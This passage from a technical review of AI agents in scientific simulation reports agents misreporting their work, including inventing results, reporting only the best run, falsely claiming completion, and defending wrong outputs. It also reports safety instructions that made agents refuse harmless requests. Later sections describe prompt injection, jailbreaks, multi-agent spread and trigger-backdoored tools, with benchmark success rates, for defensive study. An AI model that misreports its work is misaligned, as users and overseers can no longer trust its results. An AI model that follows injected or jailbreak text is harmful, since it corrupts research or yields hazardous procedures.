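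DOE wants a person to approve large or expensive jobs, deletions, software installation and changes to permissions. The approval request must show the exact action and its parameters. Teams should also set limits on retries, jobs, running time and cost, and the workflow should stop when it reaches one, regardless of the model's output. They also need a way to stop the agent from outside, such as revoking its credential. On a cluster, this should include cancelling jobs already in the queue, since they can start after the agent has stopped.

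DOE tells teams to test these limits before shared use. One useful test for a simulation agent is to give it a small job that always fails and see whether it stops at the retry limit. Another is to put a harmless instruction in a log and see whether the agent acts on it.

NERSC, the DOE computing centre that runs the Perlmutter supercomputer, is fairly permissive about agents. Users may start an agent on a login node and let it run small programs there, but not long or demanding ones. Users are responsible for everything the agent does. NERSC recommends a mode in which the agent can change files only inside its working directory, and it advises users to copy shared project files there first and save versions often. An agent with full access and no approval prompts should run in an isolated container, with no network access and read-only access to outside data.

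The recommended mode is better at protecting data from damage than at keeping it private, because the agent can still read every file that its user can read. The mode therefore would not keep the agent in Li's example out of project B.

Other centres are stricter. Clemson University bans coding assistants from login nodes and prohibits rapid loops of Slurm commands. The University of Arizona's *Agentic AI* policy prohibits unattended agents and requires the user to explicitly approve every job an agent submits. A repair loop that edits and resubmits simulations overnight would break that policy, and the university can end such a session immediately.

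## Analysing the output and writing the report

In the running example, the agent finishes the production run with a file of atomic positions and a log of energies, temperatures and pressures, but neither contains a diffusion coefficient. To calculate one, the agent has to choose which part of the run to use and how to fit it, estimate the uncertainty, and check that the result makes physical sense. It also has to tell the reader which runs it left out. Mistakes at this stage often produce no error message, because an analysis script returns a number for almost any input.

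### From trajectory to number

Suppose the pre-equilibration was too short, so the density starts the equilibration stage at 1.10 g/cm³ and approaches the true value of 1.20 g/cm³ with a relaxation time of 50 ps. The average over the whole 0.4 ns stage is then about 1% too low, while the average over the last 0.2 ns is correct to within 0.05%. An agent that averages the whole log will start the production run from a snapshot that is not dense enough. A plot of density against time makes the drift easy to see.

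The time window for the fit matters just as much. Over short delays, an ion only rattles among its neighbours, so the slope of the mean-squared displacement does not yet describe diffusion. Over long delays, there is too little data. A run of length $T$ contains only $T/t$ separate intervals of length $t$. If $N$ ions move independently, the relative error of the mean-squared displacement is roughly

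$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{3N\,(T/t)}}$$

With eight ions, this gives an error of 9% at the start of the prescribed window (10% of the run) and 24% at its end (67% of the run). The points on the curve also come from the same few ion paths, so their errors are correlated. The line can therefore look straight enough to pass the $R^2$ test and still be 20% too steep. An agent weakens the test further if it tries several windows and keeps the one that passes the threshold or agrees best with a published value.

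Uncertainty estimates go wrong when an agent treats successive values in a log as independent. If the values have standard deviation $\sigma$ and stay correlated for a time $\tau$, the error of their average over a time $T$ is about

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\tau}{T}}$$

A 0.2 ns simulation that saves the density every 0.1 ps gives 2,000 values. If their standard deviation is 0.02 g/cm³, the textbook formula for independent data gives an error of 0.0004 g/cm³ in the mean. But with a correlation time of 5 ps, the data amount to only about 20 independent values, and the true error is ten times larger. The usual remedy is block averaging, which divides the run into blocks, estimates the error from the spread of the block averages, and repeats this with longer blocks until the estimate stops growing.

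Repeat runs are the most convincing test of a diffusion coefficient. If five runs have a standard deviation of 20%, the 95% confidence interval of their average is about ±25%. An agent with such data has no basis for ranking two electrolytes whose averages differ by 15%, even though listing the averages in a table would suggest a ranking.

### CMBAgent: plausible numbers from astrophysics

In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) measured errors of this kind in astrophysics. They tested CMBAgent, an open-source cosmology agent, on eighteen tasks. Fourteen used CAMB, a program that predicts the pattern of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1 by multiplying two measures: how accurately the agent set CAMB's parameters and how closely its output curve matched a reference. An attempt without usable output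 scored zero.

Over ten attempts per task, CMBAgent averaged 0.85 when it could consult CAMB's documentation. Without the documentation it scored 0.15, so the documentation improved its score roughly sixfold. The paper's abstract instead compares 0.85 with a score of about 0 "without context", which is the score of the bare model, GPT-4o-mini, answering in a single call. The bare model mostly wrote code that failed, which is easier to notice than a wrong result. In about 47% of its attempts, the agent without documentation set most parameters correctly but still produced a wrong curve.

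Even with documentation, the agent made errors in the last steps of the analysis. On one task, it left out the option that makes CAMB return the raw spectrum in most attempts. By default, CAMB multiplies the spectrum by $\ell(\ell+1)/2\pi$, where $\ell$ numbers the angular scales, and this factor is about 160,000 at $\ell=1000$. On another task, the agent correctly calculated an efficiency for every angular scale but then replaced the whole curve with its average. The agent scored 0.09 and 0.02 on these two tasks, compared with nearly 1 on most of the others.

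The remaining four tasks were stress tests, in which the agent planned and carried out a longer statistical analysis. In each, the agent had to produce posteriors, the ranges of parameter values that remain plausible given the data. Rawat and Flek ran each test up to five times and compared the results with published values, using a recovery score on which 1 means perfect agreement.

| Data | Recovery score | Problem the agent did not report |
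|---|---|---|
| Distances to supernovae | 0.97 | It presented a value for the Hubble constant that the data cannot determine |
| Rotation of a galaxy | 0.05 | Estimates of the dark-matter mass differed almost 800-fold between runs |
| Masses and radii of exoplanets | 0.73 | The mass at which the trend changes ranged from 118 to 203 Earth masses, and one run used inconsistent units |
| Gravitational lenses | 0.00 | The result was biased, and four of the five runs produced nothing usable |

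In the galaxy test, three of the five runs also gave physically implausible values for the dark matter concentration. One run's report noted that the posterior was elongated, but none included a warning about the result. A user with only one of these runs would have seen a plot and an error bar, but a second run would have exposed the problem.

The supernova test is less clear. Changing the Hubble constant scales all distances by the same factor, and changing the supernovae's assumed true brightness has the same effect, so the data can't separate the two without an independent distance measurement. The prompt Rawat and Flek published asks the agent to fit the Hubble constant, yet they blame it for doing so without permission. The agent's fault was failing to warn that its answer reflected the range of values it had allowed in advance.

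The score for gravitational lenses is also rather harsh. The agent's ratio of 1.05 is only 3% above the published 1.019, though that difference is about four times the published uncertainty. We can't use any of these scores to predict how often a current simulation agent will fail, because there were so few runs and the model is so old.

The supernova mistake has a close equivalent in materials research. Suppose an agent has diffusion coefficients at 290 K and 300 K, each with a 10% error, and the user asks for the activation energy, which describes how strongly diffusion depends on temperature. The fitting program will return a value, but its uncertainty is about 0.11 eV, roughly half of a typical activation energy for a liquid electrolyte.

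### Conservation laws and known limits

In the graphene study, Chiang and He set a numerical criterion for each of six stages before work on that stage began. Several criteria came from conservation laws and known limits. The operator tested each criterion with a separate calculation and did not accept the assistant's explanations as evidence.

Their silent-drift case shows how a badly chosen criterion can let an error through. The check on the flow stage looked at the shape of the velocity profile, which was correct, and not at the speed. The correct inlet speed follows from the gas supply of 100.5 cm³ per minute under standard conditions, the pressure of 800 mTorr, the temperature of 300 K and the tube's cross-section of 5.07 cm²:

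$$v=\frac{100.5}{60}\times\frac{760}{0.8}\times\frac{300}{273}\times\frac{1}{5.07}\approx 345\ \text{cm/s}=3.45\ \text{m/s}$$

The same formula gives 14.6 m/s with the furnace temperature of 1,273 K in place of 300 K, which may explain the wrong value. After the value passed the check, nobody recalculated it until the sixth stage.

Conservation checks can also miss errors. In one version of the graphene model, mass balanced almost to machine precision and the graphene coverage stayed between 0 and 1, as required. But the copper was 98.5% covered after half a second, about 200 times too fast. The agent had inverted part of the formula for gas density, which made the reaction rate wrong but still conserved methane. Switching off the reaction, which had exposed the faulty transport equation, could not reveal this error because it was in the reaction itself.

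An estimate of the timescale does reveal it. Dividing the number of surface sites per square metre by the number that graphene fills each second gives a hundred seconds or more with the published parameters. Chiang and He recommend auditing the equations whenever simulated growth is more than ten times faster than this estimate, regardless of the assistant's output. Checks should therefore cover amounts, rates and limiting cases separately.

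### Why asking the agent to check itself can fail

The operator questioned the fast coverage, and the assistant, Claude Opus 4.6, defended it with the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction consumes gas with how fast flow and diffusion replace it. When the number is small, fresh methane arrives faster than the surface uses it, so the methane concentration should hardly change. Claude gave a more detailed version of this argument after a second prompt, and after a third it framed the argument differently but reached the same conclusion. Successive versions of the growth model contained different errors, including a missing term that should slow growth as the surface fills up, a fixed methane concentration and a wrong unit.

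The physics in the argument is correct, which made it persuasive, but it was useless as a check because it is consistent with almost any fault that leaves the methane unchanged, including the reaction not happening at all. GPT gave the same explanation in two other versions of the project, where errors in the density formula had reduced the reaction to almost nothing. In one of them, a test with an artificially thick piece of copper revealed the fault.

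A model trained on a lot of physics will usually produce a justification when asked "is this result reasonable?" It is more useful to ask for a number that could contradict the result, preferably before the agent has the output, and have ordinary code compare the two. Better instructions help but don't prevent every error. When Chiang and He turned findings from the literature into explicit instructions, the number of prompts needed for the last stage fell from 23 to 2 for GPT and from 11 to 4 for Claude. However, the coverage error that the agent defended occurred in one of these guided runs.

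A much larger study suggests that agents often fail to use evidence they already have. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times in a test framework called Corral, across eight scientific domains including molecular simulation with LAMMPS and placing molecules on catalyst surfaces. In a sample of the runs, a language model labelled each step as a hypothesis, test, piece of evidence, judgement, update or commitment and marked how the steps depended on each other.

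| Pattern | Share of runs in which it occurred |
|---|---|
| The agent obtained evidence and did not use it | 68% |
| The agent never updated a belief | 71% |
| The agent made a claim without testing it | 53% |
| The agent revised a belief because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| Several independent tests supported one hypothesis | 7% |

Unused evidence was most common, at 82%, in the domains that mainly require following a procedure, which include the simulation tasks. Yet the best agents came close to full marks in these domains when the task prescribed the procedure. Ignoring a result is often harmless there, since many outputs of a routine calculation need no response, but it is dangerous when the result is a drifting density or an implausible error bar. The 82% figure does not separate the harmless cases from the dangerous ones. The models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B)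 are also older than those now in use.

Ríos-García and colleagues' test is too narrow to support their conclusion that better harnesses cannot fix the problem. The choice of harness explained only 1.5% of the variation in success that their statistical model accounted for, but the two harnesses they compared differ mainly in how the model writes its tool calls, and neither forces the agent to pass an external check. In the urban wind study, a harness with such checks nearly tripled the number of tasks that earned credit, which suggests that better harnesses can help.

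*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol for making ignored evidence visible. The agent must state its confidence in each hypothesis and link every change in confidence to a specific piece of evidence. An agent that only planned its work never did this unprompted. A reviewer can see from the record which results the agent took into account, but the agent may still have misinterpreted them.

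### When the agent says it has finished

*AI科学家会撒谎吗* ("Do AI scientists lie?", 2026), a Chinese press report by 科技行者, describes FrontierChallenge, a September 2026 test. Twelve models attempted 97 research tasks in six fields, including quantum chemistry and molecular dynamics. Each task required a complete set of deliverables, such as working code, data tables, figures and a written report.

The two best combinations, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and Grok 4.6 in Claude Code, each passed 20 of the 97 tasks, or 20.6%. But GPT-5.6 Sol's average score was 87.9 out of 100, because much of its work was nearly complete. A single missing item, such as a required statistic in the report, was enough to fail a task, so a failed task did not necessarily contain a wrong calculation.

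The researchers also examined what agents said at the end of 970 Claude Code runs. The agents claimed to have completed the task in 75.5% of the failed runs and 90.1% of the successful ones. Only 1.5% of the failed runs ended with a statement that work was still in progress. At these rates, if an agent passes one task in five, its claim of completion raises the probability that it passed from 20% to only about 23%.

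Error messages during a run were no better as a warning of failure. They appeared in 94.2% of the successful runs and 80.7% of the failed ones, perhaps because agents that got further had more chances to hit errors, so users have to check the deliverables themselves.

### Invented results and selective reporting

A report can mislead even when every number comes from a real run, if the agent chose that run for its result. *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a preprint from Carnegie Mellon University, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from idea to paper. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, Nihar Shah, one of the researchers, told a conference on research integrity that both systems had invented results when experiments did not go as expected. They had also repeated experiments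 and reported only the best outcome, and it took "a lot of sleuthing" to find this out.

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) traces the selective reporting to how such systems choose among their experiments. Researchers normally choose a model by its training and validation results and keep a separate test set to measure the final choice. Agent Laboratory scores its experiments after the test results are available. In 200 trials, the scoring function's choice of candidate depended on test performance even when this conflicted with the training and validation results, so the reported test score was no longer an independent measurement.

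This work concerns machine learning and involved no physical simulations, but selecting among runs biases simulation results in the same way. If five runs of one electrolyte scatter by 20% and the agent reports the highest diffusion coefficient, the value will be about 23% too high on average. In a simulation study, published values can take the place of the test set. An agent that makes five runs and keeps the one closest to the literature will appear to have validated its method, but the published value is no longer an independent test because the agent used it to choose the run.

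The developers of both systems accept that the outputs need supervision. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, told Science that the findings were worth taking seriously. Jeff Clune, who worked on The AI Scientist, said his team does not advise publishing the outputs as they are.

### 135 generated papers

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, checked whole papers against the work behind them. Scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own research and stated what a good paper would have to achieve. Nine agents attempted each one with no time limit, which produced 135 papers along with their code and logs. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common defects, which often occurred together, were:

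- a mismatch between the paper and its code (90 papers);
- numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence (85);
- claims of completed work that the agent had not done (68).

Only two papers contained results that the agent had written into the code and presented as computed. Most of the defects therefore differed from the fabricated results that occur when an agent skips a tool call. *Beyond fabrication* later analysed the same papers and similarly found that most unsupported numbers came from the wrong experiment or run.

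The figure of 114 depends on a strict rule and on one judge. A paper failed if it violated any item on the integrity list. If Lee and colleagues had required only 90% of the items, 104 papers would have failed. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents and had the best result, with 11 of its 15 papers passing. In *Beyond fabrication*, a model from another company also graded 30 of the papers and passed twice as many, though the groups of agents ranked in the same order. *FARS* (2026), a report on a system that generated 166 papers, describes a milder standard, under which faults such as a garbled author name are noted but not counted as violations.

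The agents still differed greatly. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the check with six papers and Claude Opus 5.5 with four, while the other six agents, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, passed with none. Newer models may be improving quickly in this respect.

All 15 projects are computational, but only some resemble the simulations described here. Four concern force fields or other models of atomic energies, and two concern plasma simulations. Several others deal with quantum computing, and the rest cover topics such as imaging and colour perception. The total of 114 includes all of these fields, so it is not a failure rate for simulation reports.

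Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 papers to find out why the agents had not caught these defects. In 58 of them, the agent had treated a limited check as proof that it had met a broader requirement. Claude Fable 5, for instance, planned to test four groups of methods at two sizes but wrote a launch script that included only one size. It then built its completeness check from that script rather than from the original plan, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started.

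In 34 of the 64 cases, the agent noticed that it had missed a requirement and wrote the paper anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, saw that its new method missed a target for data efficiency and did worse on all three materials used to test generalisation, and it reported these shortcomings in the paper. Lee and colleagues count this as a failure to keep trying, which is fair for a test of research ability. But for someone who has to rely on the paper, one that reports its shortcomings is far better than one that leaves them out.

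### Reporting failed and discarded runs

A report should state how many runs the agent started, how many failed, which ones it left out and why. Leaving out bad runs can bias a result even when the rule for excluding them looks neutral. A run in which the ions happened to move little tends to give a less straight line, so discarding every run below the $R^2$ threshold, such as Paimon's unconverged ones, is likely to raise the average diffusion coefficient.

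A report on ten electrolytes can account for its runs in a few sentences: "We started 33 runs, of which three crashed and 30 finished. Three of the finished runs missed the $R^2$ threshold. The table gives averages with and without them." If the two averages differ by more than the stated error, the rule for excluding runs affects the conclusion, and the agent should have fixed that rule before it saw the results.

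Agents may also leave out failures because they are under pressure to finish. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026) tests whether such pressure leads them to fabricate or misrepresent results.

Shah's team wants AI research tools to log what they tried, what failed and what they reported. On a cluster, Slurm can already provide part of that log, because it can record every job, including the failed ones, without relying on the agent. A short program can compare the number of production jobs in that record with the number in the report. If Slurm lists 47 production jobs and the report mentions 33, the agent has to account for the other 14.

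## Prompt injection and dangerous requests

A dangerous request to an agent fails if the model refuses it. Prompt injection can succeed even when the user is honest and the model refuses every dangerous request, because the planted instructions may look like ordinary research tasks.

### Why injection works

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one text, which contains the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools and everything the tools have returned so far. The harness puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give some parts more weight than others, but this training only makes them likely to do so and doesn't guarantee it. Language models have no equivalent of the separation that a database program can keep between a query and the records it searches, which prevents anything written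 in a record from running as a command.

Simulation agents are also harder to protect from prompt injection because their work requires them to act on what they read. Paimon can take its whole procedure from a published article, and any agent with a repair loop acts on error messages. An instruction such as "Use a time step of 3 fs" may be good advice in a paper on one material but sabotage if someone has inserted it into a manual. Ignoring every instruction in retrieved text would protect an agent from injection but also prevent it from following a manual.

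In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe how tools add to the problem under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The software inserts the name and description of every connected tool into the system prompt and adds each tool's reply to the model's next input. A tool's publisher therefore writes part of the system prompt, even if the agent never calls that tool.

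### Where hostile text can enter

| Entry point | Who could write there | What it might contain in a simulation study |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and manuals | Anyone who can post a document | A recommended setting that corrupts the result |
| Database records | Contributors to the database | A note directing the agent to a different structure |
| Tool descriptions | The tool's publisher | A claim that this tool must run before any other |
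| Tool replies | The tool's publisher, or the source of its data | A false error message with a harmful "fix" |
| Logs and shared files | Other users of the cluster | An instruction to read another project's files |
| Memory | Anyone whose text the agent saved earlier | An invented project rule |
| Messages from other agents | An agent that has already accepted hostile text | A request that seems to come from the orchestrator |

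Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on 2,000 attacks during general tasks such as travel planning and literature search. The tools were real programs, and an attack counted as successful if it had its intended effect, such as changing a protected file. Attacks succeeded 40% of the time on average, but the rate depended strongly on where the hostile instruction appeared.

| Location of the instruction | Average of ten models | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
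|---|---|---|---|
| Tool description | 20% | 49% | 67% |
| Tool reply posing as a message from the user | 46% | 0.3% | 47% |
| Tool reply posing as an error message | 39% | 1.3% | 66% |
| Retrieved document | 20% | 30% | 40% |

GPT-5 almost never followed an instruction in a malicious tool's reply, but it followed nearly half of those in tool descriptions. A model's resistance at one entry point therefore does not reliably predict its resistance at another. The figures for retrieved documents are the least certain, since they are all multiples of 5% and probably come from about twenty cases per model.

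The false error messages matter most in a repair loop, because the agent is already set up to change something whenever it receives an error. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not apply to current models.

### Hazardous outputs and falsified results

An attacker may want the agent to produce something hazardous, such as instructions for making a dangerous substance. Safety training and output filters may prevent this, because the danger is visible in what the agent writes.

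Another attacker may want a false scientific result, perhaps to make a competitor's electrolyte look worse. Refusal training does not help here, because a request for a longer time step or a different force field contains nothing a model has learned to refuse, and the resulting report looks harmless.

Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, list distorted findings, corrupted references and corrupted databases among attackers' aims. They argue that these threats are serious but do not measure them, and they report that almost no benchmarks exist for several kinds of attack on scientific work, including data poisoning. They cite a medical study in which false information in just 0.001% of the training data could make a model give harmful answers while it still passed standard medical exams. The attacker in that study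 corrupted the training data, not the material an agent reads, but the result is a reason not to rely on general tests to reveal a targeted falsehood.

The 2026 chemistry benchmarks measure hazardous outputs. The closest evidence on falsified results comes from the agenda-seeding test, in which planted criteria changed the recommendations of general research agents.

### ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench

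*ChemMat-AgentSafetyBench* (Yao, Gao and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether an attacker could get a chemistry or materials agent to write out a complete hazardous procedure. The benchmark has 432 cases in eight hazard classes, six from chemistry and two from materials science. The agent can use up to four simulated tools, which search the literature, generate structures, predict properties and assess a synthesis. Some cases also give it a memory that persists between tasks.

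The attacks fall into six families. In the simplest, the user makes a single direct request. In the other five, the attacker is another language model, which writes each new message or planted record after seeing how the agent responded to the last one. The attacker cannot change the agent's model, system prompt or safety rules. A run counts towards a family only if the log shows that the hostile text arrived by the intended route. In a memory attack, for example, the agent must have saved the text and later read it again.

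A separate judge graded each final answer on four levels: a refusal or irrelevant answer, acceptance without any real procedure, a partial procedure, or a complete one. Only a complete procedure counted as a success for the attacker. Without defences, attacks succeeded in 442 of 1,728 runs (25.6%) across four models. The success rate was 36.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 35.9% for GPT-5.1, 21.1% for Qwen3.5 and 8.6% for Gemini 3 Flash.

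| Entry point | Attack | Runs | Complete hazardous procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's messages | Direct request | 384 | 28.9% |
| User's messages | Gradual change of the task over several messages | 384 | 18.2% |
| User's messages and tools | Harmless-looking tool calls that build on each other | 192 | 32.3% |
| Tool replies | Slanted evidence that shifts the goal | 288 | 29.2% |
| Tool replies | An explicit competing instruction | 384 | 21.1% |
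| Memory | A false preference or rule saved earlier | 96 | 35.4% |

The simple direct request succeeded more often than the five elaborate attacks did on average (24.6%), so much of the 25.6% reflects weak refusals rather than injection. Gemini is an exception, since it gave a complete procedure in only 5% of direct requests but in 8 of 24 memory attacks. The sample is small, but it suggests that a model that usually refuses direct requests can still be vulnerable to text it mistakes for its own notes.

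The attacker's position made almost no difference to the overall success rate. Attacks through the user's messages succeeded in 25.3% of runs, and attacks through tool replies or memory succeeded in 25.9%. In the second case, the user is honest, so the hazardous procedure goes to somebody who did not want it and can discard it. The danger is greater if the attacker can read the output or if the agent sends its plan directly to laboratory equipment.

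Slanted evidence worked better than an explicit instruction, as one might expect from agenda seeding. The comparison is not exact, because the agent always had at least two tools in the slanted-evidence cases but only a literature search in some of the explicit-instruction cases. The memory cases all used the most complete set of tools, so their high rate may be partly due to the agent's greater abilities.

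The result held across four attacker models, with average success rates from 18.4% to 26.5%. When six defences were each tested separately on the attacks they were designed for, attacks still succeeded between 9.2% and 22.5% of the time.

These figures describe what agents write, and nobody tested whether the procedures were chemically feasible. A procedure can be complete in form but wrong. Yao and colleagues also withhold the attack texts and the agents' answers, which is a sensible precaution but prevents outsiders from checking the judge's decisions. Simulation agents seldom write laboratory procedures, so the rates apply most directly to agents that also plan experiments.

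#### Tests on existing agents

Yao and colleagues also adapted the cases to five existing agent interfaces and gave each the same number of comparable harmless tasks.

| Interface | Harmful cases | Complete procedure, harmful task | Complete procedure, harmless task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKY, recipes for materials | 240 | 45.4% | 71.2% |
| ChemGraph, single agent | 264 | 22.0% | 29.2% |
| ChemToolAgent | 24 | 12.5% | 45.8% |
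| ChemGraph, several agents | 264 | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| CACTUS | 24 | 0% | 4.2% |

The multi-agent version of ChemGraph rarely completed any task of this kind, harmful or not, so it would look very safe without the last column. An operator who measures only harmful outputs may mistake an agent's inability to complete tasks for refusal. SKY refused 51 of the harmful tasks and only one of the harmless ones, so its safety training clearly helped it detect some of the danger.

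### Does the agent framework weaken refusals?

Developers usually test a model's refusals without the prompts and tools that a scientific agent adds. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (October 2026), Lee, Sriram and Erichson tested whether models still refuse harmful requests when they run inside an agent framework. They gave 50 harmful chemistry requests to four GPT models, first alone and then in five frameworks for chemistry and biomedical research: CACTUS, ChemToolAgent, STELLA, Biomni and DrugAgent.

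The direct requests used no tricks, and each model answered each request three times. A request counted as a successful attack if any answer was harmful. In the adaptive attack, a program rephrased each request based on the model's earlier answers. The table gives the range across the five frameworks.

| Model | Direct request, model alone | Direct request, in a framework | Adaptive attack, model alone | Adaptive attack, in a framework |
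|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 2% | 2–72% | 56% | 36–76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 4–50% | 2% | 38–60% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 10% | 8–28% | 10% | 28–66% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 4% | 2–4% | 2% | 8–30% |

Frameworks can greatly weaken a model's refusals, but they do not always do so. With GPT-5.2, DrugAgent raised the rate of harmful answers to direct requests from 2% to 72%, while STELLA left it at 2%. CACTUS lowered GPT-5.2's rate under the adaptive attack from 56% to 36%. No framework raised the newest model's rate of harmful answers to direct requests, but all five made it more vulnerable to the adaptive attack.

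The increase from 2% to as much as 60% for GPT-5.5 probably overstates how much the frameworks matter. Without any framework, a fixed attack that only puts the request in the past tense succeeded on 26% of requests with this model, so an adaptive attack that succeeded on only 2% missed existing weaknesses. Lee and colleagues ran each adaptive search only once because of the cost, so nobody knows how much the result would vary.

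The tests did not identify why the frameworks increase harmful answers. GPT-5.5's rate under the adaptive attack was 54% with STELLA, 52% without STELLA's external tools and 56% without its memory. Biomni's rate rose from 56% to 60% without tools. The frameworks' instructions and division of work remain possible causes, but they depend on each other and are hard to test separately. With GPT-5.2, ChemToolAgent improved accuracy on a science exam and DrugAgent more than halved it, yet both increased harmful answers, so a general loss of ability does not explain the increase either.

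GPT-5.5 was the only judge, and no chemist checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Almost none of GPT-6-Luna's answers in DrugAgent counted as harmful, even though it explicitly refused only 9% of direct requests. If it failed to help mainly because its chemistry was poor, a model that is better at chemistry could give more harmful answers.

CACTUS had very different results in the two studies. It never produced a complete procedure in Yao and colleagues' test, but with GPT-5.5 it gave harmful answers to 60% of requests under the adaptive attack. The first test asked for a long procedure in a single exchange, which CACTUS is not built to provide, while the second asked for a short answer and let the attacker keep trying. An agent's safety score therefore applies only to the kind of request tested. An operator should repeat the test after changing the model, instructions or tools.

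### How malicious prompts spread between agents

In a system with several agents, one compromised agent can pass hostile instructions to the others. *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues, 2025) studied this in a simulated chemistry facility run by seven agents, including a manager, a literature specialist and a robot operator. After the agents had begun a normal project, the attacker sent a malicious message to one of them, but never to the manager or the robot operator. The attack succeeded if any agent ran code that would have wrecked the laboratory, so the message usually had to spread to other agents first.

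Without defences, the attack succeeded in 23% of simulations. The agents usually rewrote the original message as an ordinary work instruction rather than forwarding it word for word, so a filter that looks for the attacker's wording could miss every copy after the first.

Peigné and colleagues tested two kinds of defence, each in a passive and an active version. One added a general safety instruction to every agent's prompt. The other, which they call a vaccine, gave each agent a false memory of receiving a malicious message and handling it safely. The active versions also encouraged the agent to warn other agents. To test whether the defences made agents less willing to accept harmless requests, the researchers sent them unusual but harmless ones and counted how many the agents accepted.

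| Defence | Attack succeeded | Accepted harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 87% |
| Passive instruction | 13% | 52% |
| Active instruction | 12% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 17% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 10% | 88% |

The safety instructions halved the number of successful attacks but also made the agents much less cooperative. One version of GPT-4o accepted 92% of harmless requests without the instructions, but only 17% with them. Such refusals would be a serious problem in simulation work, where legitimate instructions often look odd. For example, an agent trained to be suspicious might well object to giving hydrogen the mass of tritium.

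The vaccines kept cooperation intact on average, but they did not work reliably for every model. The passive version did not help GPT-4o mini, which failed in half the simulations with or without it. Each combination of model and defence had only 36 simulations, so the small difference between the active vaccine and the instructions may be due to chance. All the models date from 2024, and accepting an odd request is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. The comparison still shows why anyone who tests a defence should also measure how much legitimate work it blocks.

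### A risk record for the whole study

Checking each step separately can miss dangers that build up over several steps. For example, an agent might read an unpublished structure file, convert it to text and send the text to an online analysis service. Each call may be permissible, but together they disclose confidential data.

Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SciTrace*, address this with a risk record that follows the study through four stages: forming the idea, experimenting, writing and reviewing. At each stage, a language model reads the record so far and assigns one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "block". The overall level after $k$ assessments is the highest so far,

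$$R_k=\max(r_1,\dots,r_k),$$

and it rises one step further if certain kinds of risk occur together. A concern about the original idea therefore remains visible when the agent starts its experiments.

Before each tool call runs, a second component, the verifier, checks whether the research request is harmful, whether the call is unsafe on its own, and whether it completes a dangerous sequence with earlier calls. It then allows, changes or blocks the call, and suggests a safer alternative if there is a problem.

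Swaminathan and colleagues compared this system with SafeScientist, an earlier one whose safety checks work independently. With the model Qwen2.5-72B, the share of safe tool calls rose from 78.1% under SafeScientist to 92.5%. The verifier alone reached 89.7% and the risk record alone reached 79.2%, so the verifier accounts for most of the gain. The risk record contributed more than the verifier to rejecting harmful requests. SafeScientist's monitor had approved every call in 80 tasks where GPT-4o judged the whole sequence of calls unsafe. The verifier detected 63 of these tasks.

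The extra checks made a run 37–44% slower. The evidence is also weakest for physics and materials science, because GPT-4o did the scoring and its scores matched human ratings less closely in these fields than in biology and chemistry. Another drawback is that taking the maximum means the overall level can never fall. A single false alarm at the start of a long simulation campaign would still count at the end unless a person could clear it.

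### Tools that turn harmful on a trigger

Testing a tool before use does not help if the tool behaves normally during the test. In *Trust No Tool*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) built 1,970 test cases around tools with a hidden trigger and harmless tools that look the same. The agent tries each tool three times and then proposes a final call, which a defence must allow or block. With a malicious tool, the final call does harm only if its arguments match the trigger.

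| Defence | Harmful calls it allowed | Harmless calls it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Search for suspicious keywords | 93% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge, with the full history | 22% | 80% |
| Trained scorer, final call only | 5% | 89% |
| Trained scorer, history only | 13% | 41% |
| Trained scorer, history and final call | 5% | 19% |

The last three rows use the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B. It could tell most harmful calls from harmless ones only when given both the history and the final call. The best of six models, Mistral-7B, allowed 4% of harmful calls and blocked 5% of harmless ones. With unfamiliar tools, the system allowed 2% of harmful calls but blocked a quarter of harmless ones.

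The scorer works because the malicious tools behave irregularly before the trigger. In a published example, two of the three trial calls reported inconsistent checksums. If a tool showed no irregularity before the trigger, the scorer would have nothing to detect in its history. The tests involved general tasks such as editing documents and searching the web, and the harm in every case was an unsafe action rather than a false number.

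A malicious analysis program could return the correct diffusion coefficient for every test file but a shifted value for one particular salt. Testing the program on a known case would only increase the user's confidence in it. It is safer to recompute the final number from the saved trajectory with an independent program.

### What each defence can see

Yao and colleagues tested six defences that operate at different points. Among the first four, the limit on tools applies only to attacks through tool replies, and the other three apply only to attacks through tool replies or memory. The last two defences cover all six families.

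| Defence | What it examines | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark untrusted text as data | Where the text came from | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| Repeat the user's task at every turn | The original task | 25.9% | 20.4% |
| Detect injected instructions | The wording of replies and memory | 25.9% | 19.1% |
| Limit the agent to tools relevant to the task | The task and the requested tool | 24.6% | 15.0% |
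| Screen candidate substances | Candidates and the final output | 25.6% | 11.0% |
| Look up known hazards in a registry | The identity of the substance | 25.6% | 9.2% |

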